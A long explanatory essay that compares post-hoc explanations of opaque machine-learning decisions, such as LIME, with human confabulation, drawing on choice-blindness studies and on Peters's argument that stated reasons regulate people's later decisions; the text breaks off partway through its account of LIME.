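# Post-Hoc AI Explanations and the Self-Correction in Human Reason-Giving

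## Black-box decisions and the claim that people are just as opaque

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable. It is needed mostly because of deep neural networks, which learn to sort cases from large sets of examples and end up with millions of interacting numbers that even their developers cannot read as rules. Many methods in the field leave the network unchanged and explain its outputs after it has produced them. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much such an explanation is worth, and much of the disagreement is about how it compares with the explanations people give. People also explain their decisions after making them, and psychologists have found that these explanations are often wrong. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argued that the comparison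 overlooks what happens afterwards, because a person who has given a reason tends to act on it from then on, while the usual sort of explanation system leaves the model it explains unchanged.

In a scenario adapted from hypothetical examples by Peters, a manager rejects a job applicant and, when asked why, says that the CV showed too little relevant work experience. The company later uses a machine-learning model to sift applications. The model rejects another applicant, and a second program adds a line to the letter saying that the main factor was a lack of relevant work experience. The two applicants receive nearly the same explanation, and neither can tell whether it is true. The manager may have disliked the applicant within the first few seconds. The model may have used work experience, grades, a health record, age and gender in combinations that nobody has a name for.

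Young (2022) noted in a research digest for the British Psychological Society that, by early 2022, some American states required companies that hire with algorithms to explain the steps of the process, while human recruiters, like judges and doctors, were not legally required to explain every decision.

### What the terms mean

An opaque model, or black box, is a model whose outputs people cannot trace to an intelligible set of causes, even when they have its code and parameters. In *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2022), Zerilli distinguishes three kinds of access. A person can understand a simple linear regression all at once. A long list of rules is too much to take in at once, but a reader can still check it piece by piece. A deep network permits neither, although every one of its calculations is open to view, because the effect of each input depends on the others in too many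 ways to disentangle. Zerilli calls such a system a "mathematical glass box", a phrase from the ethicist David Leslie, and puts human beings in the same class as deep networks.

Opacity also depends on who is asking, so a system that a developer understands can still be a black box to the person with a right to an answer. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, point out that a technical account may satisfy another developer without helping that person understand the decision.

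The line in the second applicant's letter is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that the model itself or a second system produces afterward. The second system is often a simpler model that imitates the first, so it has to infer the reasons for the rejection from outside. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names the factors that produced the output. It is plausible to the degree that it convinces its readers, whether or not it is faithful.

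People may prefer a plausible explanation to a faithful one. Buckner (2021) describes a 2018 system for which Upol Ehsan and colleagues collected the justifications people gave while playing the arcade game Frogger, then trained a program to attach those justifications to similar moves by a neural network. People liked the borrowed justifications better than a robot that only announced its moves, and better than one that reported the network's own confidence values, which Buckner takes to be perhaps the most causally accurate of the three. Ehsan's team conceded that the justifications had no direct causal link to the moves. Liking an explanation for the wrong reasons is a problem because explanations can raise users' confidence in an AI output without making their judgments more accurate, according to research reviewed in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*.

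The manager's sentence is a reason explanation, meaning that it cites a consideration that favoured the decision from the decision-maker's point of view. Whether the program's identical sentence can also be one is disputed, since it is far from clear that a recruitment model has a point of view. A manager who cites work experience while knowing that the real ground was the applicant's accent is lying, whereas one who sincerely believes the work-experience reason when something else decided the matter is confabulating. Confabulation is the case that matters here, because appealing to the manager's honesty will not expose it.

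### The equal-opacity argument

In 2018 a select committee of the British House of Lords took the view that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. For deep networks, the committee added, this might mean waiting. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, objected that the committee was asking of machines, in law, medicine and finance, something that the people now doing those jobs cannot supply either. Their objection is the best-known version of what Peters calls the equal opacity argument. Spelled out, it runs:

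1. People often do not know what caused their decisions, and they put together their reasons afterwards, without a direct view of those causes.
2. Human decision-making is therefore as opaque as the workings of an opaque model.
3. People's reason explanations are nonetheless good enough to justify their decisions, official ones included.
4. Equally opaque decision-makers should meet the same standard of explanation, unless some other difference between them calls for a different one.
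5. Post-hoc explanations of the kind people give are therefore good enough for opaque models too.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument of Zerilli and colleagues to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. The argument therefore depends heavily on the comparison between AI and people.

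The third premise draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining what a thing does: from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Zerilli and colleagues use the example of Mary, who stays in on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. An account of her neurons would be far longer and wouldn't help anyone, including Mary, understand why she stayed in. They argue that a judge explaining a sentence gives the same kind of explanation as Mary, but with more beliefs involved. They conclude that explanations of machine decisions should also take this form, and they give car insurance examples from work by Reuben Binns and colleagues. One lists factors such as age and night trips, with plus or minus signs to show their influence. In another, the driver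 learns that they would have qualified for the cheapest rate if they had done 10% or less of their driving at night. A similar explanation could be useful to a rejected job applicant.

Zerilli and colleagues allow exceptions to the fourth premise. They think a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if it became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They reject the suggestion that algorithms need closer scrutiny because one algorithm can rule on millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that high stakes should raise the standard for whoever is deciding. They also give no weight to the fact that nobody can punish an algorithm, arguing that punishment exists to correct bad motives and algorithms have none. This second answer seems hasty, since the company that deploys the algorithm does have motives.

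Buckner reaches a similar position from the study of animal minds, where researchers have learned to distrust comparisons between real animals and idealised humans. He uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of judging other minds by human standards while overrating how well humans meet them. His version of the argument depends on distinguishing what caused a decision from whether it was a good decision and what would justify it. A single explanation may not answer both questions. People assume that their own justifications do, but the psychology suggests otherwise. Buckner's conclusion is more guarded than the numbered argument. He thinks deep networks have no fundamental interpretability problem that human minds lack, though he grants that there may be good reasons to demand more of them anyway.

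Zerilli's 2022 paper proposes a standard for comparing machine explanations with human ones. Zerilli wants an explanation to be brief and to let people predict, clearly better than chance, what the system will do with new inputs. Its predictive accuracy should be no worse than that of the explanations human decision-makers give. Zerilli sees no reason to expect machines to fall short of this standard, because current systems of the relevant kind have no deceptive motives and are unlikely to be more complex than a brain.

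This demand is modest but hard to check, because Zerilli concedes that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's reasons reflect their motives. Peters, writing the same year, knew of no study that had compared the predictive accuracy of the two kinds of explanation. An explanation can also predict well without being faithful. Suppose the recruitment model actually rejects applicants for being young, and most young applicants have little experience. A note that cites inexperience would then predict most of the rejections but name the wrong factor. Zerilli accepts that an explanation citing race, for a reoffending model that used only criminal history and age, would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores. But for an applicant who suspects age discrimination, an explanation that cites inexperience would be worse than no explanation, however well it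 predicted the rejections.

*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* applies the argument to law, holding that only the quality of the justifying reasons should count because the motivation behind a human decision is also a black box. Reed and colleagues describe how courts already deal with this opacity. Courts ask a doctor who misdiagnosed a patient to explain how they reached the diagnosis, and accept such explanations even though some are formed only afterwards.

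### Stockings and photographs

The evidence for the first premise goes back to 1977, when the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review that included experiments of their own. In one, researchers posing as consumer surveyors laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was of the best quality. People tended to prefer pairs further to the right, and picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

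The effect shows up only in the tally of many people's choices, which only the researchers had, so no single shopper could have spotted it by looking inward. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked why they did something consult shared, common-sense theories about what usually causes such behaviour. Quality is a sensible reason to choose stockings, so people cite it. When the theory happens to be right, the report is right too, but it feels no different from a mistaken one to the person giving it.

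Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues produced the same kind of error more dramatically and called it choice blindness. In their first experiments, published in 2005, 120 participants chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in about 13% of these trials. Including those who reported a suspicion later, the figure was at most 26%. In the remaining trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which could not have been why they chose the other face. The researchers found no difference in how specific, emotional or certain these explanations were compared with the ones people gave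 for their real choices.

Buckner also cites older findings on split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the connections between the brain's two hemispheres, often to control seizures. An experimenter can show only the right hemisphere an instruction to get up and walk. The patient gets up, and the left hemisphere, which handles most language but never received the instruction, produces a reason, such as that the patient wanted a Coke from the kitchen.

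None of these participants was deciding anything important, and Zerilli and colleagues try to make up for this with material on officials. They quote a researcher who reckons that much of a human lending decision depends on the first few seconds and on how much the lender likes the applicant. A review they cite found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors to a similar degree, although the great majority of both do their best to be impartial. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome without a precedent to support it may search until they find a justification. Even a judge who states how much weight each factor received in sentencing cannot show how they arrived at those weights.

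This is good evidence that people can confabulate fluently and without noticing, but much weaker evidence about how often they do so when they had real grounds for a decision. The stockings did not differ in quality, so any reason that cited quality had to be wrong. Peters points out that participants in the photograph study gave reasons only for a choice they had not made, so the results show that they missed the switch but not whether they could have explained their actual preference. A manager who rejects a CV with two months' experience for a post that requires five years is in a different position from either group, because the CV gives a real ground for rejection. That manager may be confabulating too, but we cannot work out how likely that is from the 2005 figures.

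### Two replies that grant the psychology

In 2021, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure accepted this kind of evidence but resisted the conclusion, arguing that the individual mind is the wrong thing to compare with a network. In Peters's summary, Maclure's reply is that institutions govern human decisions through judicial norms and social checks, which may make up for the limits of individual thinking, and that algorithmic decision-making has no equivalent. On this view, the hiring manager is one part of a process. A job description set the criteria before any CV arrived, a colleague on the panel can ask why one applicant failed and another didn't, and an unhappy applicant may be able to complain to someone else.

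Zerilli and colleagues had responded to this argument before Maclure published it. They say appeals are more limited than people imagine, because higher courts often need to give permission first and are reluctant to disturb a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable. They add that groups do force their members to produce justifications, but may not care much whether these are good. They cite an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues (1978), in which people were more willing to let a stranger jump a photocopier queue when the stranger added that he or she had copies to make, which was true of everyone in the queue. They admit that a photocopier queue differs from a public committee. Finally, they argue that if a group is more transparent than a single machine, the comparison is unfair, because a group is also more transparent than a single person.

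That last point does not weaken Maclure's argument much. Most contested decisions are made in courts, hospitals and personnel departments, so a fair comparison should judge human decisions in those settings. But a company can also put a model inside an institution, with auditors and a right of appeal to a person, and Maclure himself allows that the answer to opaque AI may be institutional rather than technical. His reply therefore supports demands on the organisations that automate decisions, but it does not show that a single manager is less opaque than a single model. Peters notices this too, and thinks Maclure conceded more than the evidence required.

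*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a paper on medical AI, extends the social reply to include knowledge that outsiders already have. It argues that defenders of equal opacity focus on how neither people nor machines can present their own reasons. But an observer who knows the social norms around a human decision can often explain it without the decision-maker's help. For example, an applicant who knows that a firm hires from three universities can explain their rejection, even though the manager might sincerely deny that explanation.

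Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, dispute the fourth premise and give two grounds for a double standard in some situations. Their first example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's automatic stability system, which pushed the nose down. Explained from the intentional stance, the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing too steeply and acted accordingly. That explanation is correct, but it omits the design's heavy reliance on a single sensor, which investigators needed to know about.

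Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that explanations from design matter for people as well. When someone with a neurological disorder swears involuntarily, the disorder explains the swearing, not an intention to insult. But they see a practical difference, which is that engineers can usually inspect and change an algorithm's design, whereas nobody can do much of either with a brain. They argue that this control brings responsibility, which justifies holding algorithms to a higher standard by default. Other considerations can override that default, for example when it would keep a powerful but opaque algorithm from being used where it could bring a breakthrough.

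Their second ground concerns what they call proper black boxes. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs, each the colour value of a pixel, which decides whether a picture contains a dog partly by computing

$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

No belief about dogs corresponds to that quantity. An explanation system may approximate it in ordinary words, but nobody can check whether the approximation is faithful, because nobody knows what the original feature means. For such a model, the Mary sort of explanation is unavailable, which leaves only explanations from design.

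The Lion Air case shows what a design explanation achieves when the design is intelligible, because the aircraft's stability system was conventional engineering. Every parameter of a deep network is on record too, but a rejected applicant would learn nothing from a printout of them. Zerilli's 2022 paper also accepts that malfunctions may call for a detailed understanding of the system, which removes much of the disagreement over the aircraft. The two sides still disagree about true black boxes. Zerilli argues that an explanation may be highly idealised as long as it tracks the system's behaviour, while Günther and Kasirzadeh doubt that an approximation nobody can verify will track it reliably. The argument about responsibility is stronger, because the company did not design its manager, but it did choose the recruitment model, the records the model learned from and the score below which it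 rejects people, and it can quickly change all three.

### From "often wrong" to "never more transparent"

Neither reply contests the second premise for a single person explaining a single decision, and Peters finds a gap there. Zerilli and colleagues cite evidence that people are "frequently mistaken" about their motives, and conclude by rejecting the assumption that human decisions are comparatively more transparent than algorithmic ones. Peters takes this to mean that human decisions are never more transparent. Frequent error cannot support that claim, because even if managers were wrong about their reasons half the time, they would be right the other half, and they might be right far more often about some kinds of decision than others.

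The reading is a little harsh. One can deny that human decisions are generally more transparent than AI decisions and still accept that some are. Zerilli and colleagues describe AI as somewhat worse in some respects and better in others, and Buckner denies only a fundamental difference. But their conclusion about regulation depends on something close to the strong claim, because a single standard of explanation for people and machines has to suit the settings in which people explain themselves well. The experiments with stockings and photographs don't measure how common those settings are.

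The experiments described here also stop early, because the researchers compared a stated reason only with a past choice. The manager who has just put a rejection down to inexperience has another CV to read, perhaps in front of a colleague who heard the reason. Buckner notes in his survey of the psychology that people's rationalisations seem to serve social acceptance, self-esteem and "future-oriented control" more than accuracy about the past, and he counts this against their transparency. But if the control works, the manager's next decision should be easier to predict from the reason given for the last one.

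## How stating a reason changes what a person does next

Philosophers of mind call the control that a stated reason might exert "mindshaping". On this view, when people ascribe beliefs, desires or reasons to themselves and each other, they are partly trying to make minds fit the description. The more familiar view treats these ascriptions as mindreading, in which an observer works out what someone is thinking in order to explain or predict what they do. A parent who tells a small child "you're sorry you hit your brother" may be wrong about what the child feels and still be teaching the child how to feel about hitting. In *First-person Folk Psychology*, de Bruin (2016) writes that supporters of mindshaping accept that people also read minds, but think this is easier because everyone has learned to behave in ways that others can interpret.

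### What a stated reason commits a person to

Suppose the hiring manager rejected an applicant out of dislike but sincerely told a colleague that the CV showed too little relevant experience. According to the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki, whose work Peters draws on, people who say they believe something take on a social role, and others may then expect them to affirm it when asked and to deny the opposite. By the same logic, the manager has taken on the role of someone who rejects people for inexperience, and the colleague can expect the manager to reject the next inexperienced applicant too.

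That CV may belong to somebody the manager likes. If the manager notices the conflict and marks the applicant down, inexperience now helps determine the decision, as the manager wrongly said it did before. If the manager lets the applicant through, Peters expects a colleague who sees this to complain of inconsistency rather than conclude that inexperience is only sometimes a reason for this manager. Peters thinks the complaint would be hard to understand if the manager had only been describing a past event. The prospect of such complaints gives the manager a motive to check the second decision against what he or she said about the first. This influence on the speaker's later decisions is the regulative effect of a stated reason.

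The philosopher Victoria McGeer argued in 1996 that statements about one's own mind have "forward-looking" truth conditions. Suppose a manager falsely says, "I rejected her because she lacked experience." The manager's later decisions can't make that statement true, but they help settle whether the more general claim it implies, "I reject people who lack experience", is true.

*Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?* (De Bruin and Strijbos, 2019) illustrates this with an invented participant in the stockings experiment. Josephine picks the pair on the far right because of its position but says she likes the knitting pattern. Afterwards she buys only stockings with that pattern and recommends them to friends. De Bruin and Strijbos agree that she was wrong about why she chose the first pair, but they think she has earned the right to be taken at her word about her taste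 in stockings because she has lived up to what she said.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to do to live up to a statement. Richard Moran holds that someone who asks themselves whether they believe it will rain should make up their mind by thinking about the weather, not by searching for an existing belief. On his view, they take responsibility for the belief by declaring it. Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, object that making up one's mind often isn't enough. They describe a parent who concludes, after honest reflection, that time with the children matters more than a promotion, but who keeps working late. The parent can reflect again every week and reach the same conclusion, but eventually the other parent stops listening and wants to see practical steps.

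Moran thinks that managing oneself in this way means treating one's own mind like someone else's. McGeer sees it as an ordinary part of keeping one's word, and her version suits Peters's argument better. A manager who sincerely reaffirms that experience matters may go on favouring likeable applicants, but one who fills in a scoring sheet before the interview is more likely to stop. The wider philosophical dispute is still open. Gertler (2018), in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, defends the rival view that people know their own attitudes through evidence. The regulative effect could still occur if that view is correct, since people who know their own minds only from evidence can still try to act on what they have said.

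People may not need an audience to come up with a reason. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (2018) cites studies in which Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked people to think about the reasons for their attitudes. People produced doubtful reasons even though they were told that nobody would read what they wrote. The paper's explanation is that people want to have met an obligation to know why they hold their attitudes. If so, a reason given in private might also bind the person who gave it, but the studies show only that people come up with such reasons without an audience.

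### Choosing the same face again

Peters's main evidence that people align their conduct with their reports comes from follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, in which researchers secretly replaced the photograph a participant had chosen. Peters cites *From Change Blindness to Choice Blindness* (Johansson, Hall and Sikström, 2008) for the finding that participants later kept choosing the face they had given reasons for. The paper's abstract mentions a memory test in which people often remembered the replacement picture as their own choice. A fuller account of repeated choices appeared in 2013.

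*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports that experiment, which repeated the card trick with 40 people, most of them students. Participants explained their choice for six of the 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped the photographs in three of those six. Participants also rated both faces for attractiveness and then went through all 15 pairs again, without swaps or explanations.

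When there had been no swap, participants chose the same face as before 93% of the time. After a swap they had not noticed, they did so only 44% of the time, more often choosing the face they had first rejected. After a swap they had noticed, or later said they had suspected, the figure was 83%. At the end, participants rated every face again, one at a time, on a ten-point scale. The original favourite led its rival by 1.2 points without a swap and by only 0.2 points with one, counting noticed and unnoticed swaps together. This difference was about 0.7 standard deviations and came mostly from higher ratings for the face they had first rejected.

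The swap also avoids a problem in earlier research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual design, people rate some objects, choose between two of them and rate them all again, and the chosen object's rating goes up. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the ratings diverge in the same way when people choose after both ratings, when the choice can't have influenced either. The choice reveals a preference that the first rating had measured badly. This can't explain the results with the faces, because the experimenter decided which face the participant ended up holding.

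If the 2013 figures are typical, Peters's summary is a little too strong, since participants went back to their first choice in 44% of the cases where they had missed the swap. The experiment also can't separate the effect of giving reasons from that of believing you made a choice, because participants explained their choices whether or not there had been a swap. It lasted only one session, and in 2014 Fumihiko Taya and colleagues, also working with faces, found a change of preference shortly after the false feedback but none a week later.

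### Political opinions a week later

Changes in political opinions seem to last longer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked people at Lund University in Sweden to mark on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 policy statements, such as whether the state should take schools back from local municipalities. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant. The software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. All participants read each statement aloud and said what their answer meant. Half of them, picked at random, also had to give reasons for it. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong to them.

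The 140 participants in the final analysis corrected 48% of the switched answers and accepted the rest as their own. They answered the same questions again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week. The table shows the share of answers that were on the opposite side of the scale from the participant's original opinion.

| Type of answer | A few minutes later | About a week later |
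|---|---|---|
| Switched, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Switched, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Not switched | 11% | 12% |

On a 100-point scale, accepted answers had moved about 22 points further towards the false position than corrected ones when participants answered again the same day, and about 13 points further a week later. Accepting a switched answer went with a same-day shift of roughly 17 points among participants who had only read it out, and explaining the answer added almost 10 more. There was no sign that this extra shift faded faster than the rest over the week. A second experiment with 232 participants replicated the findings. In it, people who did better on a short test of analytical thinking corrected more of the switches, but people who were more involved in politics did not. *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg's doctoral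 dissertation on studies carried out close to real elections, also identifies confabulated reasoning as an important part of how the attitudes changed.

These results are the best available evidence for Peters's argument, but the large figures come from comparing answers that participants accepted with answers they corrected. Participants sorted the answers into these groups themselves, and they tended to accept switches on questions where they had felt less sure. The randomized comparison, between all switched and all unswitched answers, shows a smaller effect of about 13 points on the same day and under 5 after a week.

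The result for giving reasons has a similar weakness. Across all switched answers, people who were asked for reasons did not shift detectably further than people who weren't. The difference appears only among the switched answers that people accepted, and those asked for reasons accepted somewhat fewer (47% against 56%). Having to explain an answer may have alerted some people to the switch, so the accepted answers in the two groups could reflect a different mix of opinions. The replication makes a chance result less likely, but it used the same design and so has the same weakness.

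Nobody in either experiment confronted participants with what they had said earlier, so fear of criticism is not the obvious explanation for the shift. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that giving reasons may help people remember the new attitude. They also cite a 1954 study by Irving Janis and Bert King, in which people who argued aloud for an estimate, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years, moved towards it more than people who did not argue for it. If people persuade themselves in this way, stating a reason could affect what they do even when no colleague is watching. Peters expects the regulative effect to be strongest where others check decisions, as in medicine and the courts, but these experiments do not test that.

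### Why people adopt reasons they have made up

Coming to believe reasons invented after the fact seems like a design fault. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, gives the example of people at a racetrack who think a horse is more likely to win once they have bet on it, even though the bet is no evidence about the horse. Similarly, someone who wants a biscuit and knows that the biscuits are in the kitchen might walk into the living room by mistake. Deciding that they never wanted a biscuit would restore consistency, but they would still be in the wrong room and would now have a false belief too.

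Cushman answers that many actions come from instinct, habit or social norms rather than reasoning. These often guide behaviour well, because natural selection, past rewards or other people's experience has shaped them. A baby who crawls to the edge of a drop pulls back by instinct, without believing anything about heights. If the baby then concludes that it pulled back because it believed heights are dangerous, it has explained its action falsely but gained a useful belief. Cushman calls rationalization a "useful fiction" because it turns what the instinct contains into a belief that the child can reason with later, for instance when deciding whether to climb a tree.

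Older theories also address rationalization. Leon Festinger, in his theory of cognitive dissonance, proposed that people find conflict between their thoughts and actions unpleasant and revise their thoughts to end it. Daryl Bem proposed that people work out their own attitudes by watching what they do, much as an observer would. Other theorists think people rationalize mainly to look good to others. Cushman regards these accounts as largely compatible with his own, since they mostly describe how rationalization works and he is asking what it is for. The last account is harder to reconcile with his than he suggests, because if people pick reasons for how they will sound, what they learn from their own behaviour will depend on what their audience wants to hear.

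A manager's instant dislike of an applicant might contain useful information that rationalization could extract, such as years of seeing which new employees left within a month. It might equally come from a prejudice about accents. Cushman claims only that rationalization is useful on average and over time, so a prejudiced manager doesn't refute the claim, but a rejected applicant cares about the individual case. In the experiments, a card trick or a piece of software had produced the choices that participants went on to defend, so those choices contained no such information.

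### From one case to the next

In the studies of faces and policies, researchers asked people about the same faces and policies again. Peters's argument requires more, because the manager's second applicant is a different person. The manager's reason, the weight given to experience, has to carry over to the new applicant. Josephine carries a reason over in this way when she looks for the knitting pattern in new stockings, but she is a hypothetical example from de Bruin and Strijbos.

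The legal scholar Frederick Schauer explained in his 1995 article *Giving Reasons* why a reason given for one decision should carry over to others. A reason is always more general than the decision it supports. "Too little relevant experience" covers every applicant with a similarly thin CV, including many the manager has not met. Someone who gives that reason is therefore committed to deciding the other cases it covers in the same way, unless something else outweighs it. This is a familiar constraint on judges, who may have good grounds for giving a narrow reason, or none, when they can't foresee future cases.

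Schauer's argument concerns what a judge owes to later litigants. Experiments are needed to find out whether judges or managers meet that obligation. Researchers could easily test this by asking managers to explain a single rejection, then measuring how much weight the factor they named carries in their next 20 decisions, compared with its weight in the decisions of managers who gave no explanation. The studies of faces and political opinions make it more likely that explaining would increase the factor's weight, but they don't show that it would.

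### Changing the conduct or withdrawing the reason

A person whose words and actions don't match can change their actions to fit what they have said, or change what they say to fit their actions. De Bruin and Strijbos call the first upward self-regulation and the second downward self-regulation. De Bruin's 2016 paper gives the example of someone who works seven days a week and assures a partner that the relationship matters. They can become more predictable by cutting their hours or, after several failed attempts to do so, by admitting that work comes first.

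If the manager starts to judge people by their experience, later applicants get a more accurate explanation, but the first applicant is still rejected and still has a false account of why. If the manager instead admits that experience had little to do with the decision, that corrects the false account and gives the first applicant grounds to ask for another look.

The choice-blindness experiments show that stating a reason can change a person's later opinions. Someone who had wanted the state to run the schools could oppose the idea a week later because a tablet had misreported their view and they had defended the misreport. Their later answers matched their stated reasons better than their original opinion did. This made their answers easier to predict, but it also entrenched an attitude they had not held before.

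There is less evidence that people withdraw bad reasons. De Bruin and Strijbos predict that the people who chose stockings, once they had accepted that position influenced them, would probably say so if they took part again. They also report that in the 2008 study, 85% of the participants who had noticed no switch believed they would notice one in a similar experiment. When the researchers revealed the trick, some participants doubted that it had happened. De Bruin and Strijbos expect that a video would change the doubters' minds.

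*Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* describes a study by Emily Pronin and colleagues in which pairs of participants took a test of "social intelligence" and learned that one of them had scored above average and the other below. High scorers were more likely to call it a good test. The researchers then explained that people tend to judge tests in self-protective ways. Participants accepted this more readily about the other person than about themselves.

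The timing of a request for reasons probably affects which kind of correction follows. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and found that people think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who know the audience's views tend to shift towards them, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. Rejected applicants usually ask for an explanation after the decision, so their requests are likely to prompt this kind of defence. An employer who wants managers to drop bad reasons would do better to tell them, before they read any CVs, that someone will question them about how they decided.

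### Whether rare complaints show that reasons are accurate

Peters also offers an argument that doesn't depend on experiments. To live up to a stated reason, a person needs to know a lot about their own dispositions. If people were generally wrong about why they decide as they do, they would regulate themselves badly and others would keep accusing them of inconsistency. Peters observes that such accusations occur but are not pervasive, and infers that the reasons people report capture the real causes of their decisions reliably overall, though not perfectly.

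The idea comes from de Bruin and Strijbos, who are more cautious about it. They too find it highly implausible that people could be systematically wrong about the causes of their decisions and still right about what they will do. But they add that people judge each other's explanations partly by whether they save face and preserve trust, and that nobody expects perfect consistency. They leave open how critical people are of the reasons they hear. If listeners are lenient, even a fairly unreliable speaker will hear few complaints.

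Peters gives no figures for how often people complain, and in hiring, silence is easy to explain because each applicant sees only one decision. A manager who cites lack of experience but actually rejects people for being young would look consistent to almost everyone, since young applicants usually have less experience. To expose the manager, someone would have to search many old applications for young candidates with unusually long CVs.

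The premise about self-knowledge is doubtful too. Gascón (2021), in *Why Did You Really Do It?*, quotes Timothy Wilson's conclusion from several studies that people explain their own responses about as accurately as strangers do, even though the strangers have none of the private information that is supposed to help. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross similarly concluded in 1980 that people mostly get the causes of their behaviour right when an observer with the same outward information would too. In Gascón's example, a person who buys a bottle of water and says they were thirsty is surely right, but anyone watching would have given the same explanation.

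Stated reasons still have some value. Most decisions are like buying water, and common sense explains them well enough for people to seem consistent. The scarcity of complaints about inconsistency is therefore evidence mainly about ordinary cases, where people hardly needed an explanation, and little evidence about unusual influences that people don't suspect. In Bibb Latané and John Darley's research on why bystanders fail to help, people were less likely to step in when others were present, yet participants denied that the others had affected them, however the researchers put the question. An acquaintance would not have thought to accuse them of inconsistency.

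The evidence also doesn't establish what Peters infers from it. Josephine's explanation of her first purchase was wrong, but nobody would complain about it, because she then buys the stockings she says she likes. A lack of complaints shows at most that what people do after giving a reason fits that reason fairly well.

### Weak will, trained intuition and learned bias

People also fail to act on reasons they sincerely hold. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia, and Peters accepts that it limits the regulative effect. De Bruin describes a smoker who has decided to quit, reconsiders the decision whenever the craving returns and reaches the same sensible conclusion each time. A partner suggests avoiding situations that lead to smoking and asking friends not to offer cigarettes. The stated reason then affects the smoker's behavior indirectly, by leading the smoker to change their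 surroundings.

Peters mentions a related technique that psychologists call an implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". A manager might resolve to reread the experience section before giving a score whenever an applicant seems likeable. The response may eventually become automatic. Peters reports that studies have found such strategies effective, although some work better than others.

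Automatic responses also matter to Peters because a fast intuition may have begun as slow, deliberate thinking, even though psychologists often contrast the two and people usually can't say how an intuition arose. For example, a medical student learns explicitly which symptoms support a diagnosis and why. Teachers correct the student's mistakes, and with practice the judgement becomes quick and effortless. Years later, the doctor may be certain of a diagnosis but unable to reconstruct the grounds for it. Peters argues that this opacity is less troubling than it looks, because other people examined the reasons before the doctor absorbed them.

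That defence depends on what the profession taught. Peters acknowledges that people absorb stereotypes and discriminatory habits in the same way, and that these then bias expert judgement. A new recruiter may learn from senior colleagues that graduates of three universities "fit in", and after a few hundred CVs may find those applicants more impressive. If the recruiter then says that experience is what counts and tries to act on it, they will correct the decisions that feel wrong to them, and favouring the three universities won't be one of those.

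According to de Bruin, McGeer's remedy is for people to learn to see themselves as they see others, as subject to influences they can't detect by introspection. A recruiter, for example, would review their own past decisions as an outsider would, counting who got an interview and comparing the result with the reasons on file.

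## Why an explanation system does not change the model it explains

A manager who gives a reason for rejecting one applicant will also decide about the next, whereas a program that adds reasons to rejection letters explains decisions made by a separate model. Peters argues that nothing the program writes can influence that model, so the regulative effect of giving reasons is absent. Whether that is right depends on how such programs work.

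### How LIME explains a decision

A prominent example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It explains one output at a time. It works with any model because it only needs to send the model inputs and record the outputs.

Suppose a recruitment model reads the text of a CV and gives it a score between 0 and 1. LIME first divides the CV into parts people can understand, in this case words, even if the model converts the words into long lists of numbers. It then makes thousands of copies of the CV, removes a random selection of words from each, and runs every copy through the model. The score might rise when "trainee" is missing and fall when "supervisor" is.

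LIME gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original CV. It then fits a simple equation that approximates the model's scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each word present. This equation is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates an opaque one. To keep the equation readable, LIME limits the number of words in it, to ten in many of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments. The words with the largest amounts become the explanation, perhaps "trainee" counting against the applicant and "supervisor" in favour.

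In symbols, $x$ is the original CV, $f$ is the recruitment model and $g$ is a possible surrogate from a family $G$ of simple models. LIME chooses the surrogate

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \bigl[\, L_x(f, g) + \Omega(g) \,\bigr]$$

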